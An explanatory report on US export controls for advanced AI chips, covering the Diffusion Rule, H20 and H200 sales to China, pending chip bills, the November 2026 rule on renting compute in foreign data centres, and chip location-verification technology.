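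The least favoured group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. A summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Applications to export to these countries, or to companies based in them, faced a presumption of denial.

All other countries were in the middle group, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Malaysia and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. Each had a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Officials would presume approval until the licensed chips reached the cap and refuse further applications after that. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by giving the United States certain assurances.

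An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the cap in H100-equivalents is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Perkins Coie gives the same figure, roughly 50,000 high-end chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, that is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The planned ByteDance cluster in Malaysia would alone have exceeded the country's cap for all three years. Its 36,000 Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) chips, each a little over twice as fast as an H100, come to roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents.

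Small buyers and large data-centre operators each had a way around the national cap. Under the low-volume exception, a buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not raise it by setting up subsidiaries. Because only licensed chips counted towards the cap, 30 unrelated companies in one country could together have imported another 50,000 H100s a year. The bureau would still have known about most of these imports, because exporters had to send it the buyer's certificate within 30 days and notify it before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more.

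Large operators could apply to become "validated end users". A company based in the favoured group could get a universal authorisation, which let it build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power inside the favoured group and could place no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s, for example, could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in any one country, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

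Other operators, including those based in the middle group, could apply for a national authorisation covering one country. Each authorised company had an allowance that rose every quarter until 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips under either authorisation did not count against the host country's cap.

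| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country in the middle group, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country with government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One nationally authorised operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

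An authorised operator could have accumulated more than six times its host country's cap. The caps therefore limited each country's computing power less than they first appear to. They mainly pushed large projects towards operators that had accepted American supervision.

Under that supervision, operators had to report twice a year how many chips of each type they had in each facility. Those with a national authorisation also had to list their customers and explain how they would show that the chips had stayed in the country. Their data centres had to meet American government security standards, with no windows in the server areas. They had to remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese companies from their supply chains. The bureau could inspect their records and sites. In effect, the United States would have had a partial register of chips, of the kind Malaysia is now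 struggling to set up.

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for the most powerful models whose developers had not published them. This was the first American export control on AI models themselves.

The rule came closer than any other government measure to letting one state allocate AI compute worldwide. The American law firm Gibson Dunn described the result as "global and metered access" (*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025). A single office in Washington would have set each country's share, kept a public count of how much each country had used and reviewed the figures for later years. But the rule set no total for the world or for the United States, and companies in the favoured group faced no national cap. It also could not restrict Chinese chips outside American jurisdiction.

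The caps were never tested, because the Trump administration announced shortly before the May 2025 compliance date that it would withdraw the rule. The bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal repeal came later.

### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

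The Trump administration kept the licensing system but used it differently. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, although the chip was below the published thresholds. The government can impose such a requirement by letter to a single company, without changing the general rule. In July the administration let sales resume, and in August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed in return to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from Nvidia's AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and few bought it.

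The next offer was a far better chip. After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the arithmetic speed of the H20. On 15 January 2026 the bureau published the rule that moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just below the limit of 21,000. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the main conditions:

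- Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50 per cent of the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home.
- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.

Under the 50 per cent limit, the number of chips China can buy rises and falls with American purchases. The testing condition brings chips from Taiwan into the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff before going on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share as an import duty.

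Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". However, Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that the government did not approve Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

The licences were generous on paper. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite records released in November by Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the approvals would total almost 18 times the three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule would have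 set for India or Switzerland.

None of the approved chips had shipped by that date. After that, the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were stored in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue.

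The last two figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in that quarter, they would have sold for $4,000 each, perhaps a tenth of the usual price. Presumably Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or the estimate for Hong Kong is too high. Either way, Chinese companies were using only a small part of what Washington had approved.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. Nvidia's Colette Kress gave no reason. Beijing's restrictions are one possible explanation. In early December Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

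### What Congress would change

The executive branch made all these decisions, from the worldwide caps to the H200, under broad powers that Congress gave it in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau could tighten or loosen the rules without a vote. Two bills would reduce that discretion.

The AI Overwatch Act would write a ban on selling the best chips to some countries into law. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in the revised bill as permanent. Under a permanent ban, a president who wanted to sell Blackwells to China would need Congress to change the law. If the ban can end after 18 months, the decision could return to the executive before the next president takes office in January 2029.

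In the short run the ban would change little, because the administration already refuses to license Blackwells for China and Trump has repeatedly said he supports this. But it would prevent a repeat of the H200 decision with a better chip. Because the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, the bureau would apparently keep its discretion over it. The bill also contains provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House added provisions of this kind.

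The MATCH Act would take decisions about exporting chipmaking machines away from other governments. The Netherlands now decides whether ASML may export a machine to China, and Japan decides for Tokyo Electron. American officials have had to persuade both countries to tighten their rules. When the bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment exported from either country. Under the MATCH Act, American officials would first negotiate with the allies for a set period. If the negotiations failed, the administration would have to impose the controls on foreign companies directly.

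Negotiators have softened one part of the bill. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already have. The current version would allow this with permission from the US government. That is a real concession to ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, but the Dutch company would still need American approval to repair its own machines there.

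Congress is considering both bills as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets military policy, along with the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips abroad. The House of Representatives passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version already contained all three chip measures. Leaders of both chambers then agreed to include them in the joint text, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker to approve this, on 3 December. According to Eastland's sources, negotiators expected to release the text within days.

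The bills were therefore close to becoming law in early December 2026, but both chambers still had to pass the joint text and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so including the chip bills in the package improved their chances. A chip measure can still be dropped, as in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got the GAIN AI Act removed. That act would have given American companies priority access to advanced chips. If the package failed before the new Congress met on 3 January, the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills. The Speaker would then be Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, who supports the chip provisions.

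### For and against control by one state

The strongest argument for American licensing is that it already exists. The rules of October 2022 took effect within two weeks, while a treaty would have taken years. The United States already had inspectors, penalties and a licensing office, and the foreign direct product rule let it apply its controls to factories in Taiwan. A scheme that needs China's consent makes no sense if the aim is to keep powerful chips from the Chinese military.

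But a single state can reverse its policy as quickly as it sets it. Within a year of publishing the Diffusion Rule, the United States had dropped the rule's worldwide caps, blocked the H20, unblocked it and offered China the H200. A large data centre takes years to plan and build, so an investor in Malaysia or India could not have known at the start of a project which American rule would apply at the end. The AI Overwatch Act would make one part of the policy more stable, but also harder to relax if circumstances changed.

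The state that issues the licences has economic interests as well as security ones. When the US government takes a share of the sales, it earns more by approving licences, whatever the security risk. The Diffusion Rule would have required American cloud companies to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States, which would have protected chips from theft but also favoured the American economy. Countries affected by such decisions have some reason to doubt that security is the only motive.

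Critics of the H200 sales say that every chip sold adds to China's computing power at a time when its own factories cannot make enough good ones. Huang has long argued that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market, because shutting them out could help their Chinese rivals. Beijing's behaviour gives him some support, since it is holding back 600,000 chips that Chinese companies want, apparently because it believes that buying them would harm its own industry. The controls did not create China's ambition to make its own chips, though. The bureau says that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades.

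The H200 episode also shows that a seller can withhold chips but cannot make a buyer accept them. Offering chips gives the United States little bargaining power if China would rather build its own, and refusing to sell them does less harm each year that Chinese manufacturers improve. For now, a refusal still hurts China because Huawei's share of shipments is small.

An export licence governs only chips that go abroad or to foreign companies. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute therefore need no export licence to train a model of any size in a data centre in the United States. For people who worry about dangerous AI in general, and not about China in particular, this is the largest gap in export licensing.

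## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Export licensing also left a gap for Chinese companies. A company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a neighbouring country, because a customer who logs in to a Malaysian data centre from Shanghai never receives a chip. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licensing to much of this business with a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and BIS collects comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027.

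### Why renting escaped the earlier controls

Export law mostly deals with things that one party sends to another. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the seller "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and calls it widely cited. Cloud companies had based their compliance procedures on the advice for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

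The October 2023 chip rule came close to covering rentals. It required a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that entity was. The example in the BIS regulation is a Chinese cloud company operating outside China, which would keep the chips in its own building. The regulation did not mention a Malaysian company that keeps the chips and rents them to a Chinese customer.

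In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers about data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it called such training a red flag, a warning sign that exporters must investigate, but only for possible links to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial renting still appeared to be legal.

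A large trade developed on that understanding. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). One customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a deal worth around $100 million. This gave it nearly all the benefits of buying the chips, except that it could not move them. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*.

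### The control on data centres

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States that they know provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with access to more than 12 million TPP. The same rule covers access by companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

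BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than its treatment of direct sales to Chinese companies, which still face a presumption of denial for chips more powerful than the H200 class, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore, in principle, rent Blackwell chips that BIS would not let it buy. Nobody outside the government knows how likely that is, because BIS has not explained what it will consider.

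BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres" so that an operator can't stay below the threshold by, for example, putting 700 H100s in each of three buildings. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads or copy data between them so that they work as a whole. A digital connection is enough. BIS does not add together data centres run by unrelated operators, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five operators. It would struggle to train one large model across five separate sites, but it could much more easily run a finished model for the public, because each site can answer its own share of the requests.

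"Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, an exporter must now obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers. These checks must cover whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The exporter must then resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

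A supplier can therefore no longer protect itself by not asking questions. The rule will be hardest on data centres that honestly do not know the answers, such as the Malaysian landlords whose tenants bring their own servers, because BIS treats "we can't tell" the same as a refusal.

Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. Those without a licence face "future export restrictions", but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not said what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that BIS does not identify the prohibition these licences would lift. If an operator received its chips lawfully in 2024 and has had the same tenants since, it has not exported or transferred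 anything that would obviously need a licence.

The one exception covers capacity that Chinese companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what online shops and social media show each user. The exporter then needs no licence under § 744.24 but must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new text, images, video or software does not qualify.

The exception for recommender systems could help ByteDance, since TikTok relies on recommendations. But ByteDance also faces allegations that it trained its Doubao language models on Nvidia chips in rented South-East Asian data centres, and a cluster used for both purposes would not qualify. The same chips can do either, so BIS would depend heavily on what the exporter reports. Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but the preamble gives existing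 operators that serve them only 90 days before they need a licence.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

The number of H100s at the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The National Law Review article makes the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
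| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a small cluster by industry standards. Its H100s would cost about $30 million at $40,000 each and fill 95 servers, which draw about 1 megawatt before cooling. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. INF Tech's 32 racks in Indonesia come to about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold, and the cluster ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would be more than a hundred times the threshold.

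The threshold can also be expressed as the amount of training it permits. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. At half of peak speed, which is on the optimistic side, the chips would perform

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A company renting just under the threshold could do that much computation in three and a half months. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch's estimate, or 21 months of renting. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would need more than 40 years. The threshold therefore keeps Chinese companies from renting enough computing power in one place to train a leading model, but they can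 still adapt existing models or train mid-sized ones.

It is less clear whose use counts towards the 12 million TPP limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the limit as applying to access for "companies" from the restricted countries, while another article in the National Law Review (2026) describes access for "a company". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, they use 15.8 million TPP in total. The operator needs a licence if BIS adds up their use, but each start-up alone is far below the limit. Katten advises operators to track use for each group of related customers, and a cautious operator would also track the total.

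### Subsidiaries, intermediaries and new tenants

If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore wants to buy advanced chips, its supplier needs a licence because the parent company is in China. This requirement has applied since 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the 31 May announcement that drew attention in Malaysia. Exporters had become unsure whether it still applied because the Diffusion Rule moved it to another part of the regulations, and BIS then stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The May guidance confirmed that the requirement still applied, but allowed bona fide data centres to keep running the chips they had.

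If the subsidiary rents instead, the new 12 million TPP threshold applies, and so does a second test from BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. BIS argues in the preamble to the November rule that chips were always "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them indirectly or remotely used more than 50 per cent of a data centre's computing power. A subsidiary that rents 500 H100s in a data centre with 10,000 is below both limits. If the data centre has only 900, the subsidiary is still below 12 million TPP but uses 56 per cent of the capacity, so BIS would say the exporter needed a licence.

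The second test could affect ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani in Malaysia, which Nvidia considered lawful. BIS's position implies that if ByteDance used more than half of a data centre's capacity, the supplier should have had a licence from the start. BIS advises companies in this situation to disclose the violation voluntarily.

A Singapore company can also have Chinese owners without being a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The licence requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, but the required customer checks also cover who controls the company, partly to catch "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that individuals in China own or control. Other law firms read it more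 narrowly, so the requirement may or may not cover a start-up whose Chinese founders moved it to Singapore.

Suppose a Japanese company rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand and uses them to train a model for a client in Beijing. The Japanese company has no Chinese parent, but BIS says in the preamble that access is "for" the Chinese client if the customer trains models for it, takes part in their training or provides models to it. An exporter needs a licence if it has reason to know this. To find out, the exporter would have to learn about the data centre, its customer and that customer's client.

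The wording on providing models could apply broadly. BIS now writes "super intelligence" where its earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", so "SI models" presumably means AI models in general. A European developer might rent chips in Norway, train a model there for its own purposes and later license it to a Chinese company. None of the law firms explains whether the data centre would then need authorisation, or whether selling access to the model over the internet would be treated the same as handing over the model itself.

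The third case is a data centre that received its chips for local customers and finds a Chinese tenant two years later. Although the chips have not moved and may still have the same owner, BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an "in-country transfer", so the operator needs a licence before the tenant can use more than 12 million TPP. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and even if they were installed before the rule existed. Under the wording of the rule, the operator might also need a licence if a Chinese company bought an existing tenant.

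Anyone who supplies covered chips without a licence must now warn the recipient that renting computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies requires authorisation. But the supplier does not control the data centre operator's later contracts, and BIS would usually learn of a change only if the operator applied for a licence or somebody else reported it. The threat of losing future American supplies is weaker for an operator that has no plans to expand and whose chips have several useful years left.

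### Five countries and the Emirates

BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence whoever the customer is, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It reviews applications case by case, considering the quality of each country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS, which gives Malaysia a reason to complete its own record of data centres. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

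Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. Microsoft, for example, can bring H200s into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Exporters must report each month what they shipped under the exemption, including the product, its TPP, the quantity, the final destination, and the parties and their ultimate parents. The exemption covers only the licence for the destination, so § 744.24 would still apply if Microsoft's Malaysian data centre rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

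Data centres in most of Europe need no licence for ordinary customers, so their suppliers mainly have to check who rents the chips. This requirement is narrower than the Diffusion Rule, whose caps would have applied to many European countries.

Law firms disagree about whether the rule adds a sixth country, the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight includes it among the new licence requirements, while WilmerHale and Katten list only the other five. According to Legal 500, which gives the clearest explanation, most shipments of advanced chips to the Emirates need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. No licence is needed if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved companies.

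This continues the favourable terms that BIS granted in July 2026. The Emirates had already needed licences since 2023, so the rule does not put the country in Malaysia's position, although the provision is new. The data-centre control still applies in the Emirates, and an approved Emirati company would need a separate licence to rent large clusters to Chinese customers.

### Chip factories and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule

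A Chinese company can also design an AI chip and have a foreign manufacturer such as TSMC make it. The manufacturer cannot always tell what a chip is for, so since January 2025 BIS has presumed that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre AI chips, and therefore need a licence, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. In an April notice, BIS (2026) said the manufacturer could do so by relying on a designer BIS had approved, an approved packaging company, or a designer that met the criteria for "authorised" status.

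The November rule removes some of these options when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country of concern or one of the five newly added countries. In those cases the designer itself generally has to be approved or authorised, and a packaging company's attestation about what the finished chip contains is no longer enough.

Factories and packaging companies also need a licence to send a data-centre AI chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. This provision may hurt companies with no connection to China. Only designers based in Taiwan or a country on one of two favoured lists can become authorised, and Holland & Knight point out that this excludes Israeli companies. An Israeli designer without approved status would face disruption immediately.

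The same rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups, national caps, low-volume exception, special authorisations for data-centre operators and control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Much of the new system would fail without it, because the chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, are usually made in Taiwan.

The Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips could enter Malaysia, whoever used them. The new rule doesn't limit the total, but counts the computing power available to Chinese companies. It also applies to smaller amounts, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

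### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list and let BIS require licences and impose penalties for it. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the November rule.

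BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. WilmerHale therefore questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The firm also sees signs of disagreement within the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

The rule calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This is a reasonable defence for new shipments, because the exporter is sending a physical chip abroad and export rules have long made licences depend on what the recipient will do with a product. An agency can also ask Congress for clearer powers without conceding that it has none.

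The argument is weaker for chips already abroad. A Thai operator that signs a contract with a new customer provides a service and transfers nothing in the ordinary sense. BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover such services. The 90-day deadline is even harder to defend, because it applies to operators that may not have changed anything.

BIS's most contentious claim is that the 2023 rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user. BIS had not said so clearly before, and its general advice on computing services suggested the opposite. The National Law Review article mocks the idea that companies had been under this prohibition for years without seeing it. A company accused of breaking it before November 2026 could reasonably reply that it had followed BIS's published advice.

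Congress could remove much of the doubt about future cases. The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on foreign data centres might give part of the rule a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act would go further, but it would lapse when the outgoing Congress ended unless the Senate passed it first.

The November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them were never exported. A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Malaysia could therefore try to rent one in Virginia. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was already one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June to deal with such customers. The bill would let American cloud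 companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, a much weaker measure than requiring a licence.

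## Location checks and controls built into chips

Under the November rule, BIS still relies on exporters and data-centre operators to tell it where chips are and who uses them. Technology in the chips, or software on the same servers, could let BIS check some of this information. Proposed tools have three functions. Location verification shows where a chip is. Activity monitoring shows what the chip is doing, from its power use to a record of the models it has trained. Use limits prevent the chip from doing certain things, such as working in a large cluster or running without a permit.

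People often confuse location checks, usage monitoring and use limits, partly because one product can combine two of them. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software shows operators where their chips are and how heavily they are used, but cannot switch the chips off or change how they run. Fear of a remote shutdown is therefore a reason to oppose use limits, but not a reason to oppose location checks.

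### Measuring distance by signal delay

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss using this to check locations without visiting the data centre. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A check of this kind has five steps:

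1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms which chip answered, and records how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.
5. Servers in other places repeat the check, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the resulting circles.

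The calculation in the fourth step is

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, it has covered at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the sender, whatever route the signal took. If the signal travelled only through optical fibre, where light moves at about 200,000 km a second, the limit is about 1,000 km.

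The real distance is usually well below the limit, because cables don't run in straight lines and the network equipment and the chip take time to process the message. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius in fibre. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is close to the server, while a slow one proves very little. A regulator could clear an owner on the basis of a fast reply but would need evidence beyond a slow reply to accuse one.

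All of this assumes that the secret key is still inside the right chip. Scher and Thiergart see protecting this key as the main security problem, and expected location checks to need better protection against tampering than chips had in 2024.

The method works best when the forbidden country is far away. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, and light takes almost 13 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. Delays from network equipment and software alone can exceed that, so a chip that had never left Hanoi might fail the test.

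Delay measurements are almost useless very close to a border. Many of Malaysia's data centres are in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a delay check could not reliably show which side of the strait a chip was on. It would also miss a move between two buildings in the same city. Location checks would not detect remote customers at all, so ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia could pass every one.

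### How accurate the checks are

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports compulsory location checks, makes the most specific public claim about their accuracy. In *The Chip Security Act*, it puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km) and says that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100. The group does not say how many chips were tested, where they were, or how often the result was wrong.

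An accuracy of 50 miles (80 km) cannot hold everywhere. A signal in fibre takes 0.8 milliseconds to travel 80 km and back, so a single measurement could guarantee that accuracy only if a server was nearby and the total delay was very short. Elsewhere, the checker would have to compare the chip's delays with those of other machines at known locations, which can give a good estimate of the chip's position but not a firm limit. The 50-mile figure is plausible in a region with many servers and direct cables, but unproven in places with few of either.

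American trade associations want location checks "validated at a global deployment scale" before any law requires them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it. The criticism is fair, but published test results would strengthen the fund's case. Researchers could get such results without a global trial by placing a few hundred chips at known sites in countries such as Malaysia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, then publishing the errors.

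Nvidia's own monitoring system is already running on more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Data-centre operators install a small program that sends information from their servers to Nvidia's cloud service. The program records each chip's workload, memory traffic, power use, temperature and errors, and Nvidia has published its source code for operators to inspect (ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software estimates location from such data and from network delays. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also confirms cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and its configuration is unaltered.

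Nvidia (2026) introduced Fleet Intelligence for general use in May as a tool for "visibility and optimization". In November it became a tool for export compliance, when Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of South-East Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States and would physically inspect chips after delivery.

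Nvidia has not published the system's accuracy either. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company has not given a date for the requirement or explained how it will verify locations during audits. Nvidia has not said what happens to operators that refuse. If all 100,000 chips were B200s, they would come to about 230,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 1 per cent of the AI compute that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

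Jacobs argued that the software could do little against smuggling as long as operators could decline to install it. The new requirement to run it partly answers this objection, because a chip that stops reporting gives Nvidia a reason to investigate. For this to work, Nvidia would need to know which chips each operator should have. Regular reports would still be better than occasional counts. Jensen Huang said in November that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips at Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diversion, but a count shows only where the chips were at that moment.

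### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, one of the measures attached to the annual defence bill, would require some form of location check for export-controlled advanced chips and products that contain them.

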